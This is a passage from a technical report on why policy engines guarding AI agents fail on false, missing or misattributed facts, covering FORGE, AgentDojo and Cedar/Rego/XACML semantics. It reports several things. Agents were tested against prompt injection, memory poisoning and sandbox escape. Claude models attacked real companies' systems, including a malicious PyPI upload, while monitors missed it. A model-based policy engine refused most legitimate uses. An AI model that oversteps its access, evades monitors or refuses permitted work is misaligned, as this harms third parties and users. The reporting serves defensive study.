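An error rate of 2% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because the four payment rules use eight attributes between them. If each attribute is wrong in one case out of 400, the chance that at least one is wrong is just under 2%.

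These averages describe ordinary business, where errors fall more or less anywhere, but an attacker chooses which fact to falsify. Suppose only one vendor record in 10,000 has a wrong account number. A thief who changes the account number in V17's record makes it wrong for every payment to V17, so among the payments he cares about, the context term is 1 and the limit guarantees nothing. He also needs only one attribute that is easy to falsify and can change the verdict, even if the other seven are impossible to falsify.

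Ray reaches a similar conclusion about guards tuned on past cases. Conformal calibration can set a guard's threshold so that its error rate on new cases stays below a chosen level, although sometimes only by blocking everything. The guarantee requires the new cases to resemble the old ones, so it doesn't carry over from harmless cases to an attacker who alters how a case looks to the guard. A test on recorded runs also may not predict how the guard performs in use, because a refusal can change what the agent tries next.

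### Where one policy engine failed

Tripathi and colleagues at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania also tested a policy engine. Its "algebra" combines policies from different parts of a company so that the result is never looser than any of them. The combined policy permits only the tools that every policy permits, uses the smallest budget and requires human approval if any policy does. They proved that this is the least restrictive combination that satisfies all the policies, but the proof assumes that the engine has the right facts.

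In a test of 1,936 proposed actions, 842 violated a policy. The engine stopped 798 of those, or 94.8%, while agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. A simpler system based on job roles and lists of permitted tools stopped 67.1%, and agents completed 90.7% of their tasks. An action counts as stopped if it didn't go straight through. The engine denied 619 of the 798, requested human approval for 121, and in the other 58 cases told the agent to save its work before its budget ran out. It also interfered with 4.2% of the legitimate actions, twice the rate of the simpler system.

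The 44 violations that got through are more informative than the total. The last column sorts their causes into the five kinds of wrong fact, though some of the assignments are debatable.

| Violation | Attempts | Missed | Main cause of the misses | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text triggers a forbidden tool | 133 | 7 | Unclear purpose of the tool call | Ambiguous |
| Unauthorised tool call | 112 | 8 | Incomplete description of the tool | Absent |
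| Reading documents beyond one's access | 116 | 5 | Wrong label on the document | Mistaken |
| Storing poisoned content in memory | 86 | 7 | Harmful meaning that an exact-match filter missed | Forged |
| Outside action without approval | 128 | 7 | No risk tag on the action | Absent |
| Use of a service that changed after review | 62 | 1 | Old information about the service | Outdated |
| Escape from an isolated environment | 43 | 9 | Incomplete classification of commands | Absent |
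| Gaining looser rules through another agent | 104 | 0 | None | – |
| Exhausting a budget or rate limit | 58 | 0 | None | – |

Tripathi and colleagues attribute all seven causes to the context term. That fits the two rows without misses, because the runtime itself keeps the record of spending and of which agent called which. For the other rows, the runtime depended on labels and descriptions from elsewhere. The memory row is less clear, because the filter was part of the policy and its failure could equally count as a weak rule.

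The company researchers designed the engine, the test cases and the labels that marked actions as violations. They report no repeated runs or uncertainty ranges and give only the main cause for each row. The results are therefore reasonable evidence about where this engine fails, but weak evidence that another company's engine would stop 94.8% of violations.

### FORGE and its two conditions

An engine can depend less on outside labels by recording the history of each action itself. FORGE, a system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), does this with an event graph, in which each message, tool call and tool result is a point. An arrow from one event to another means that the earlier event may have influenced the later one.

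FORGE draws the arrows from the order of events. An agent's action comes after its earlier steps and the messages it has received. A tool's result comes after the call that produced it and before any step that uses the result. When two agents work in parallel, FORGE doesn't treat one as influencing the other merely because its event came first in a log. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE follows the arrows backwards and collects everything that may have contributed to it.

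FORGE's graph has an arrow to each response from every message in the model's history, because nobody can tell which parts of its input a language model actually used. This deliberate caution causes unnecessary denials when an arrow isn't needed, but a missing arrow can hide an event that the policy depends on.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and proposes an email. FORGE's rules mark the document as untrusted and the file as sensitive, and they pass each mark on to every later event that depends on the marked item. A final rule denies any outside email that carries both marks. An email that depended only on the vendor's document would go through, although the tool call might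 look much the same.

Palumbo and colleagues write these rules in Datalog, a logic language that suits chains of influence because a rule can apply to its own results. For example, an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. FORGE intercepts each call, verifies the caller's credentials outside the agent's process, waits until the graph includes everything that led to the call, and then evaluates the rules. A denial overrides any permission, and the agent receives the reason so that it can retry within the rules. In tests on airline customer service with 32 agents at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

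FORGE guarantees that an action never executes if the policy denies it, provided that two conditions hold, complete mediation and faithful observation. The payment policy needs essentially the same two. Faithful observation requires that the facts supplied to the policy correctly describe the relevant events, influences, actions and identities. Palumbo and colleagues meet both conditions by adding code at every place where an action can leave the system or a relevant event can occur.

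That code can establish what happened inside the agent system, but not whether outside records are true. One of FORGE's test policies assigns its highest trust level to values that come from the user or from records the operator maintains. Under that policy, the thief's account number on V17's record would count as trusted. The airline customer service policy uses the reason a customer gives for cancelling a flight. FORGE can accurately record that reason even if the customer made it up.

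Palumbo and colleagues also state several limits:

- Agent code that opens a raw network connection can bypass FORGE, because the added code covers only agent frameworks and common web libraries.
- People have to fix the policy before the run. If it permits something harmful, so does FORGE. A language model can translate plain-English rules into Datalog, but nothing guarantees that the translation is right.
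- If one operation starts several tasks at once, FORGE may reach a verdict before the graph is complete. The policy then gets a wrong context from FORGE's own records.

#### Security and lost work on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. Palumbo and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on 97 tasks without attacks and in 949 runs with attacks, and repeated the whole set five times. In every configuration below, the software also reminded the agent of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

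| Additional defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks by the benchmark's count | Successful attacks, excluding those FORGE fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| List of tools chosen for the task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

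The benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts the attacker's tool calls, which is why the last two columns differ for FORGE. Both FORGE policies stop nearly all the attacks, but they also block legitimate work. When nobody is attacking, the agent completes about a quarter fewer tasks under the provenance policy and about 60% fewer under the information-flow policy.

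Both policies use the event graph, but the information-flow policy blocks important actions once the agent's context contains untrusted content, regardless of where the details of the action came from. The provenance policy checks the source of each detail separately, so if the user typed V17's number, a payment to V17 could go ahead even after the agent had read a hostile invoice. More precise facts therefore recovered 29 percentage points of lost work, with almost no change in security.

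The tests used a standard attack from the benchmark rather than one designed to defeat FORGE, so a determined attacker might do better. Without any defence, a newer model than GPT-4o would probably follow fewer planted instructions.

In the attacks that still worked in the last column, the agent put the attacker's content in its final answer, for example by recommending a particular hotel. FORGE checks only tool calls, not answers. Without the reminders, the provenance policy also let through a few bad hotel bookings. The attacker wanted the most expensive hotel in Paris, on the same dates as the user's own trip. The hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the dates matched, but the policy had no rule for the user's price limit, so the attacker's booking passed the same checks as a proper one. In this case the price limit was in the user's request, so a better rule would have been enough to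 block the booking.

### Verified engines and policies that check their own inputs

A formally verified engine, which comes with a mathematical proof that it evaluates every policy correctly, can still make wrong decisions if it receives the wrong context. The engine for Amazon's policy language Cedar is one example of a verified engine. The proof shows that for every action *a* and presented context *c*, the engine returns *P*(*a*, *c*). It doesn't show that *c* matches the true context *c\**. In the earlier example, verification can reduce the limit from 210 unsafe approvals a day to 200.

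Verifying the policy engine is still useful. If a company with a verified engine pays a thief, it can go straight to checking the rules, the facts and the enforcement point, without considering whether the engine misread the rules. Verification also matters because a bug in the engine could affect every decision, whereas a wrong vendor record affects one vendor.

A more promising idea is for the policy to check its own inputs. It could require a recent date on V17's review status, compare the account number with the one on the signed contract, or escalate any payment that follows a change of account. These checks can catch many wrong facts, and a company should use them. They add information to the context that lets the policy distinguish some fraudulent payments from honest ones.

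However, each check relies on another presented fact. Comparing with the contract fails if the thief has replaced the contract too, and a date helps only if the clock that supplied it is right. Adding a fact *e* changes the policy's input from *c* to the pair (*c*, *e*), and the original argument then applies to any two cases that match on both. The checking has to end with a source that the company accepts without further proof. The policy can detect disagreement between its sources, so an extra source helps most when an attacker who controls the existing ones can't also control it.

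### A false fact without a forger

A false fact can cause harm even when nobody lies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, separate from the one in AISI's tests, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each test asked a model to find a secret hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew the connection was open.

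In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

The statement about internet access was authentic but false. It came from Anthropic's own prompt and went to the agent, not a policy engine. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it revised this view after finding that the models had discounted strong evidence that the network was real.

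In this case, the live network looked different from a simulated one. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the network was real, and the model acknowledged the possibility more often but behaved much the same. When a line in the tool's output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it.

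The false belief could also mislead the software meant to catch such behaviour. Anthropic tested a language model that monitors transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included Mythos 5's own reasoning, which led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

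Anthropic also tested a classifier that checks each action before it runs. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7% of an internal research model's actions in another of the incidents. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the classifier's instructions tell it not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise. That rule is reasonable, but here it applied to attacks on real companies.

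Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. A block on outside connections works whether the network is real or simulated, because the decision to block doesn't depend on which it is.

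## Missing facts: what policy engines do when a field is absent

A missing field is easier to detect than an incorrect value, but most policy engines keep evaluating when they reach one. Each engine has its own convention for handling the gap, which can determine whether a payment goes out. Missing fields are also common. In Tripathi and colleagues' test, missing facts were the main cause of failure in three categories of violation, which account for 24 of the 44 violations that got past the engine.

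### One payment in four policy engines

Suppose the company reduces its payment policy to two rules: payers may make payments, and nobody may pay a vendor under review. The compliance team has put vendor V17 under review. A payer's agent tries to pay V17, but the vendor database times out, so V17's review status never reaches the decision point. The company would want the payment denied.

#### Cedar

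In Cedar, Amazon's policy language, the two rules look like this:

```
permit (principal in Role::"payer", action == Action::"pay", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.underReview == true };
```

Cedar evaluates each rule separately and gets true, false or an error. It denies a request if any forbid rule is true or no permit rule is true, and allows it otherwise. Rules that produce errors are ignored. For V17, the permit rule is true because the user is a payer, but the forbid rule produces an error because it tries to read a missing field. Cedar therefore ignores the forbid rule and allows the payment. Cedar's developers have proved properties of a formal model of the language and test the engine against that model, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because Cedar is designed to ignore rules that produce errors.

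Cedar's designers considered denying every request that triggers an error, but decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 policies might refuse everything once someone added a faulty 101st. Cedar skips the faulty policy instead, and an application that needs a stricter result can read the diagnostics, which list every policy that failed. This is a good argument for skipping permit policies, since losing one can only reduce access. But skipping a forbid policy can allow a request that the policy was meant to block.

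One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), an engineer's blog post, describes a similar case. A rule forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless a field shows the call came from the administrators' network. For calls from anywhere else, the surrounding software omits the field instead of setting it to false. The rule therefore fails on the calls its author wanted to stop, and Cedar allows them.

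An existence check, written with the operator `has`, can repair the rule, but only if the author puts it in the right place. The obvious version is wrong:

```
when { context has underReview && context.underReview == true }
```

If the field is absent, this condition is false and the rule forbids nothing. Cedar still allows the payment, and now the diagnostics show no error either. The correct version forbids the payment unless the field is present and false:

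```
unless { context has underReview && context.underReview == false }
```

A schema, which lists the fields each kind of request may contain, can catch some of these mistakes before anyone uses the policy. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that tests each policy against every kind of request the schema allows and rejects any policy that reads an optional field without checking that the field exists. If the schema listed the review status as optional, the validator would reject the original forbid rule but accept both rewritten versions, including the one that lets V17's payment through.

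If the schema lists the review status as required, the original rule passes validation too. Cedar guarantees that validated policies won't produce such errors, but only if the requests and data comply with the schema. A request without the review status doesn't comply, so the application has to check its requests as well as its policies.

The application can also refuse to act on any Allow that comes with errors. This brings back the problem of the 101st policy, but the company can limit it. The diagnostics identify the rules that failed, so the enforcement point could deny only when one of them is a forbid rule. Cedar also evaluates a rule's conditions only if its user, action and resource match the request, so a broken rule about payments would block only payments.

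#### Rego

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine with its own language, Rego. The same policy in Rego is:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.role == "payer"
    not deny
}

deny if input.under_review == true
```

In Rego, Open Policy Agent's language, a missing field is "undefined", meaning it has no value. According to the manual, *Policy Language*, an expression that refers to an undefined value is also undefined. If a payment has no review status, the deny rule that checks it is undefined, so `not deny` succeeds and Rego allows the payment without an error.

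A more cautious author who wants to deny every vendor whose status isn't clear needs to write `deny if not input.review_status == "clear"`. This rule denies V17, whose status is missing, because `not` succeeds when the expression after it is undefined. The rule `deny if input.review_status != "clear"` means almost the same thing in English, but it doesn't deny V17 because comparing a missing status gives undefined rather than true.

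The line `default allow := false` doesn't help either. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* uses it to return false when a missing field keeps an allow rule from succeeding. For V17 the allow rule succeeds, so Rego never uses the default. The policy could instead set a default of "unknown" for the review status itself, so that the rule with `!=` denies the payment when the status is missing.

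A missing field can even cancel a denial whose conditions don't involve it. In an example from the manual, a rule denies users whose location isn't on an approved list and includes the username in its error message. The request has neither an acceptable location nor a username, so the function that formats the message gets an undefined input and the whole rule produces nothing. Another rule in the example still denies the request, because it formats its message with a newer method that tolerates missing values. If the location rule had been the only one, the missing username would have let the user in.

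Failed function calls also become undefined by default. If a deny rule must decode a login token and the token is malformed, the rule has no effect. Open Policy Agent offers a strict mode that halts evaluation when a function fails, but a plain reference to a missing field is still undefined in that mode.

#### XACML

XACML, the standard whose architecture most policy engines resemble, lets the policy's author choose what a missing attribute does. The reference to the attribute carries a setting called MustBePresent, shown here in shortened form:

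```
<AttributeDesignator AttributeId="under-review" ... MustBePresent="true"/>
```

If the setting is false, a missing attribute produces an empty bag, which is XACML's term for a collection of values. The bag doesn't contain "true", so the vendor rule doesn't apply. The payer rule's Permit is then the only result, and the payment goes through. If the setting is true, the missing attribute causes an error and the vendor rule returns Indeterminate. Because that rule might have denied the payment, the overall verdict under deny-overrides is Indeterminate too.

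Even the people who wrote the standard got this wrong. OASIS's *New Issue#83*, sent to the XACML committee's mailing list, corrects a passage that required Indeterminate whenever an attribute was missing, because an empty bag need not lead to that result.

An Indeterminate verdict leaves the decision to the enforcement point. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses everything except a Permit, while a permit-biased one refuses only a Deny. Griesmayer and Morisset (2013) observe in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* that whoever builds the enforcement point chooses between them. The same policy with the same missing field can therefore block a payment in one application and allow it in another.

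The system can also try again. In OASIS's *Default behavior for unrecognized resource attributes*, a 2016 discussion among committee members, Hal Lockhart explains that an Indeterminate result can include hints about which attributes are missing, so that the surrounding software can fetch them. He says this is necessary because of a "central paradox" of attribute-based access control: only the decision point has the policy, and even it can't tell which attributes a decision needs without evaluating the policy. Lockhart thinks the most common approach is to send the attributes that decisions usually need and fetch the rest on demand. For V17, a second attempt will help if the vendor database has recovered. If it hasn't, the enforcement point's bias determines the outcome.

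#### Datalog

Datalog, the logic language FORGE uses for its policies, has no separate state for missing information. A program consists of facts and rules, and anything that doesn't follow from them counts as false:

```
deny(P)  :- vendor(P, V), under_review(V).
allow(P) :- requester(P, U), payer(U), not deny(P).
```

The first rule denies a payment *P* if its vendor *V* is under review. The second allows *P* if the user *U* who requested it is a payer and nothing denies it. Because of the timeout, the list of facts doesn't include `under_review(v17)`, so Datalog can't derive a denial and allows the payment.

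This convention works well when the list of facts is complete. For example, a company can reasonably assume that anyone missing from its staff directory isn't an employee. But Datalog can't distinguish a vendor that compliance has cleared from one whose status got lost. This is partly why FORGE's guarantee depends on faithful observation.

| Engine | Treatment of the missing review status | Result for V17 | Sign of trouble |
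|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The forbid rule produces an error and Cedar skips it | Allowed | The rule appears in the diagnostics |
| Rego | The deny rule is undefined | Allowed | None |
| XACML, attribute optional | The bag is empty and the deny rule doesn't apply | Allowed | None |
| XACML, attribute required | The verdict is Indeterminate | Depends on the enforcement point's bias | The verdict itself, perhaps with hints about the missing attribute |
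| Datalog | "V17 is under review" counts as false | Allowed | None |

### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it allows an action when it lacks the information to decide, and fails closed if it denies the action. All four engines can fail open on V17's review status, but they would normally deny the payment if the user's role were missing, because the payer rule couldn't grant permission without it. In general, an engine fails open when the missing fact would have caused a denial, and fails closed when permission depended on that fact.

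Default deny doesn't prevent the failure on V17. It refuses requests that no rule permits, but the payer rule permits this payment, and the engine doesn't apply the exception to that rule.

A policy author can explicitly choose whether a missing field allows or blocks an action, but it's easy to get this wrong. Suppose a payment takes the session's total above 10,000, and the approval field is missing because no manager has approved it. A Cedar rule that forbids the payment `unless { context.approved == true }` produces an error, so Cedar skips the rule and the payment goes out. A Rego rule that denies the payment if `not input.approved` blocks it as intended, because `not` succeeds when the field is missing.

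An empty list can also cause a rule to grant permission wrongly. For example, a Rego rule might allow payment if every compliance check on a vendor's list has passed. If nobody has checked the vendor, the list is empty. Rego treats a statement about every item in an empty list as true, so the rule allows the payment.

The simplest remedy is to make the payer rule require that the vendor's status be "clear", because a missing status then leaves the rule unsatisfied in all four engines. But if the company adds another permit rule, such as one that lets finance directors make urgent payments, whoever writes it has to remember to repeat the vendor check. A forbid rule covers every permit rule, including those added later. A forbid rule that applies unless the status is present and clear is therefore the better choice for V17, since it also blocks payment when the status is missing.

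Failing closed has its own drawbacks. If every payment requires a status from the vendor database, an outage there stops all payments. One Cloud Please gives an example of a login rule that is meant to accept either a connection from the primary site or a special emergency account, but has a typo in the name of the emergency field. Cedar stops evaluating an "or" as soon as its first part is true, so the rule works until the primary site goes down. The typo then prevents the emergency account from logging in.

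For payments, escalation is often a reasonable compromise. A manager can phone the compliance team to find out what the database would have shown about V17. This works while missing fields are rare, but a long outage would send every payment to the same manager.

### Hiding a fact on purpose

An attacker doesn't need to forge anything to exploit a rule that fails open. A vendor under review would only need to overload the vendor database until it timed out. Crampton and Morisset (2012) called this kind of manipulation an attribute-hiding attack in *PTaCL*, which presents their formal policy language for systems that gather attributes from many sources. In such an attack, a user suppresses attributes to get a more favourable decision. In their example, a company lets its employees use a confidential resource unless they also work for a direct competitor. Someone who works for both gets access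 by not disclosing the second job.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi had earlier proposed a condition that rules out such attacks. They call a policy safe if it grants an incomplete request only when it would also grant the complete one. This use of "safe" is unrelated to Schneider's safety properties. Griesmayer and Morisset define a closely related condition, resistance, in terms of sets of attributes. A policy is resistant if, whenever it allows a request *q′*, it also allows any request *q* that contains all the attributes in *q′*.

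They illustrate it with an imaginary organisation, sponsored by Austria and France, whose members review one another's documents. Nobody may review a document by someone of the same nationality. For a document by an Austrian, the organisation could either refuse Austrian reviewers and allow everyone else, or allow French reviewers and refuse everyone else. PTaCL returns a set of possible verdicts when it can't tell whether a rule applies:

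| Nationalities in the request | Refuse Austrians, allow others | Allow French, refuse others |
|---|---|---|
| None given | Allow or deny | Allow or deny |
| French | Allow | Allow |
| Austrian | Deny | Deny |
| French and Austrian | Deny | Allow |

The policy that refuses Austrians isn't resistant to attribute hiding, because it denies a reviewer with both French and Austrian nationality but allows her if she hides the Austrian one. The policy that allows French reviewers is resistant, because hiding a nationality never gains a reviewer access. But it lets the dual national review the document without hiding either nationality, which is the conflict of interest the organisation wanted to prevent.

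A policy that reads only a list of nationalities cannot avoid this dilemma. If it allows a request that lists only "French", resistance requires it to allow "French and Austrian" too. The organisation needs a different fact, such as a registry's statement that the reviewer is not Austrian. This is the same remedy as requiring V17's status to be "clear", and it depends on a source that can confirm that something is absent.

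Crampton and Morisset found conditions under which users gain nothing by hiding attributes. One is that the source returns either all of a person's nationalities or none. The dual national then cannot hide just one, and if she hides both, the verdict is "allow or deny", which a cautious enforcement point treats as a denial. Another set of conditions works even when users can hide individual values, but it restricts how policy authors may combine rules. Standard XACML methods such as deny-overrides don't meet those restrictions, so policies that use them must rely on the all-or-none assumption. A company that gets its attributes from other organisations may not be able to ensure that this assumption holds.

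Griesmayer and Morisset built ATRAP, a tool that automatically checks policies for resistance. It starts with the largest relevant request and removes attributes one at a time, looking for a removal that turns a refusal into permission. The 193 members of the United Nations give 2¹⁹³ possible sets of nationalities, far too many to test. But the policy that refuses Austrians treats all other nationalities alike, so four requests are enough. If ATRAP finds no counterexample, it tries to formally prove that the policy is resistant.

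In one test on 300 randomly generated policies, 252 were resistant. Griesmayer and Morisset acknowledge that one can infer little about real policies from that proportion. Search time grew exponentially with the number of attribute values in a policy. The proof method succeeded for all 957 resistant policies in the simplest group tested, but for only 503 of 861 in a more complex group.

### Trying every possible value

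An engine can evaluate each incomplete request under every value the missing fields might have, instead of checking the policy in advance. V17's review status has two possible values. One leads to a denial and the other to a payment, so the payment should wait. If the user weren't a payer, both values would lead to a denial, and the engine could refuse immediately. If the only missing fact were a manager's approval and the session's total were below 10,000, the policy would allow the payment either way. This method therefore blocks fewer legitimate payments than a rule that refuses every request with a missing field.

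Let *E*(*a*, *c*) be the set of verdicts *P*(*a*, *c′*) for every possible way *c′* of filling the gaps in the presented context *c*. The engine allows the action only if "allow" is the only member of this set. This meets Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's condition as long as the facts already in *c* are true, because the complete request is then one of the possibilities checked.

*On missing attributes in access control* (2015) proposed this approach, often called extended evaluation, after finding that PTaCL and XACML verdicts don't always match the possible outcomes. In the reviewer example, if a request lists only "French", PTaCL returns a plain Allow under the policy that refuses Austrians. Extended evaluation returns both Allow and Deny, because the reviewer might also be Austrian.

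The same paper extends the method to probabilities. If 2% of vendors with a blank status are under review, an engine could report a 98% chance that a payment to such a vendor is allowed. But that figure is based on ordinary outages, and a vendor who causes an outage on purpose is much more likely to be under review.

The main difficulty is the number of cases, which doubles with each unknown yes-or-no field. Ten unknown fields give 1,024 cases, and thirty give more than a billion. A reviewer with one known nationality could also hold any combination of the other 192, which is too many combinations to search directly.

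Researchers have since found a way to do most of this work in advance by compiling the policy into a binary decision diagram. This is a kind of flowchart that tests one attribute value at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. For each request, the engine then follows a path through the diagram instead of listing the cases. Building the diagram took less than four seconds for each of three policies from real systems, although a diagram can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

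The organisation can also exclude impossible combinations, such as a vendor that is both cleared and under review. Otherwise the engine considers situations that can't occur and returns misleading verdicts. In one test, on a policy for managing academic conferences, every request could have become permissible with enough extra attributes. Excluding impossible combinations reduced this to 59% of requests. If an excluded combination can occur after all, the engine can miss a case that matters.

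Extended evaluation doesn't help against false values because it fills in blanks but leaves every presented value unchanged. If V17's record falsely shows that no review is open, there is no blank to fill in, so the true context *c\** isn't among the possibilities the engine evaluates. The engine then allows the payment without indicating any uncertainty.

### Incomplete tool descriptions and incomplete rules

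Agents add another source of missing facts because they often use tools that somebody else wrote. A policy may need to know whether a tool sends data over the network, and the tool's description may not mention it. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested how much this matters, using 16 tools of the kind that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Eight were harmless. The other eight were malicious variants of real tools that kept their original descriptions and worked as advertised, but also did something harmful, such as sending documents to an outside server.

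Three policy engines decided which tools to admit, using the same facts and the same output format. One used rules in a logic language related to Datalog, another was an ordinary program that added up risk scores, and the third was a language model, gpt-oss-120b, with written policy instructions. Ravindran and Deochake gave them progressively more evidence and measured how often they were right:

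| Evidence about each tool | Logic rules | Risk scores | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plus a record of its system calls | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Plus its effects in a simulated run | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Plus analysis of its source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

With descriptions alone, all three did no better than chance. The logic rules rejected five of the eight malicious tools and five of the eight harmless ones, so the missing facts caused them both to admit malicious tools and to reject harmless ones. The language model rejected nothing, but it attached warnings to five malicious tools, which counted as admission in the scoring.

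More evidence didn't always improve the decisions. Analysis of the source code revealed powerful functions in some harmless tools, and the logic rules then rejected two of them. With evidence from simulated runs, the logic rules rejected no harmless tools but restricted all eight, an inconvenience the percentages don't show. With only 16 tools, each accounts for about six percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

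An engine can also have the necessary fact but lack a rule that uses it. In the XACML committee's discussion, Erik Rissanen described a company that starts labelling documents "privacy_controlled" because of a new law but doesn't update its policy. The engine receives the label and ignores it. Another member, Martin Smith, wanted the engine to deny access whenever a document had a label that no rule mentioned. Rissanen objected that this would make some systems unusable, because many labels have nothing to do with access.

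Ravindran and Deochake's remaining experiments concern missing rules. They gave the three engines the fullest set of facts and 20 proposed tool uses, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. With complete policies, every engine judged all 20 correctly. This mainly confirms that the engines implemented the intended policy, because the researchers designed the cases and the rules together.

They then removed the explicit rules from the language model's instructions, along with a table of dangerous combinations and a fixed list of reasons for a decision. With the same facts, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. Of the 20 uses, it wrongly refused four and wrongly allowed one. The published scores imply that only six uses were legitimate, so the model refused most of them.

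Without its rules about dangerous combinations, the risk-score program made the opposite mistake, wrongly allowing four multi-step uses and wrongly refusing none. A conventional program can enforce only the prohibitions written into it, whereas a language model may use its own judgement when a rule is missing. In this small test the model erred mostly towards refusal, but the same model had admitted every malicious tool when it had only the descriptions.

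## Identity: who is acting and on whose behalf

The payer rule works only if the payment service correctly identifies the user the agent is acting for. Identity is rarely missing from a request, because most services reject callers who haven't logged in. More often, the service receives a valid identity that belongs to the wrong party. Precautions against missing facts don't help in that case, because no field is blank.

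Up to four parties can stand behind one payment, and a policy may need any of them:

| Party | In the payment example | A rule that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dana, an employee who asks for an invoice to be settled | Only payers may make payments |
| Agent | The accounts-payable agent | This agent may pay invoices but not issue refunds |
| Software running the agent | The accounts application, as registered with the login service | Only approved applications may connect |
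| Agent that passed the task on | A separate agent that reads suppliers' emails | No payment may begin with an agent that reads outside email |

### One account for the whole department

Suppose the agent logs in to the payment service through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and uses it for everyone in the department. The administrator has to give the account the payer role, or the agent could never pay anything. Dana, who is a payer, asks the agent to settle V17's invoice for 8,400. If Lee, a trainee who isn't a payer, made the same request, the decision point would receive the same facts. Both requests would therefore pass the payer rule, and no rewording of the rule could distinguish them.

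The approval rule also gives wrong results if the payment software treats each account as one session. A payment of 6,000 for Dana and one of 5,000 for another payer add up to 11,000, so the second goes to a manager even though neither payer exceeded the limit. Neither the manager nor an auditor who later reads the log can see who requested it.

Some people instead give the agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its identity specialists, describes this as a common pattern, along with running agents on a laptop under the user's own account. The payer rule then works, because the service looks up Dana's role. But the service can't distinguish Dana from her agent, so the company can't let Dana issue refunds while forbidding her agent from issuing them.

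### The confused deputy

Lee's payment is an example of an old problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.

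The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the file, but nothing checked whether the customer did. The compiler had permission, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. The obvious fixes didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse all writes to its own directory, because some people had good reasons to write there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare did add a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening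 a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a customer without a capability for the billing file would have none to give. Hardy's own company built an operating system on this principle, so he was not a neutral judge. But Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different, which fits his experience that extra rules never turned one into the other.

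An agent can easily become a confused deputy because it usually has wider permissions than the people who give it work. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint advisory *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Its credential is genuine, but the insider had no authority to make the request.

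With prompt injection, even someone who isn't a user, such as a supplier who plants an instruction in an invoice, can use the agent's authority in the same way. Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply here. His compiler was ordinary code that would have used the right authority if it had been able to specify which one to use. A language model that has read the planted instruction may choose the wrong authority, so software outside the model has to choose.

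*DelegateGuard* (2026) takes this approach for agents that pass tasks to one another. A trusted component converts the user's authorisation into a grant that specifies the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many times agents may pass the task on. An agent can pass on all or part of its grant but never add to it. If Dana's grant covers one payment to V17, an assistant that only reads the invoice can receive permission just to read it.

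The paper proves that this stops several attacks, including attempts to gain authority that the previous agent lacked or to reuse a revoked grant. It also proves that a monitor of this kind can't prevent every leak if it ignores the content and quantity of the data. If outsiders can observe a destination that the grant permits, the agent can leak confidential information by sending it there. For instance, an agent with permission to write to supplier V17 could include another supplier's prices in its message.

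### Having a tool and being allowed to make a call

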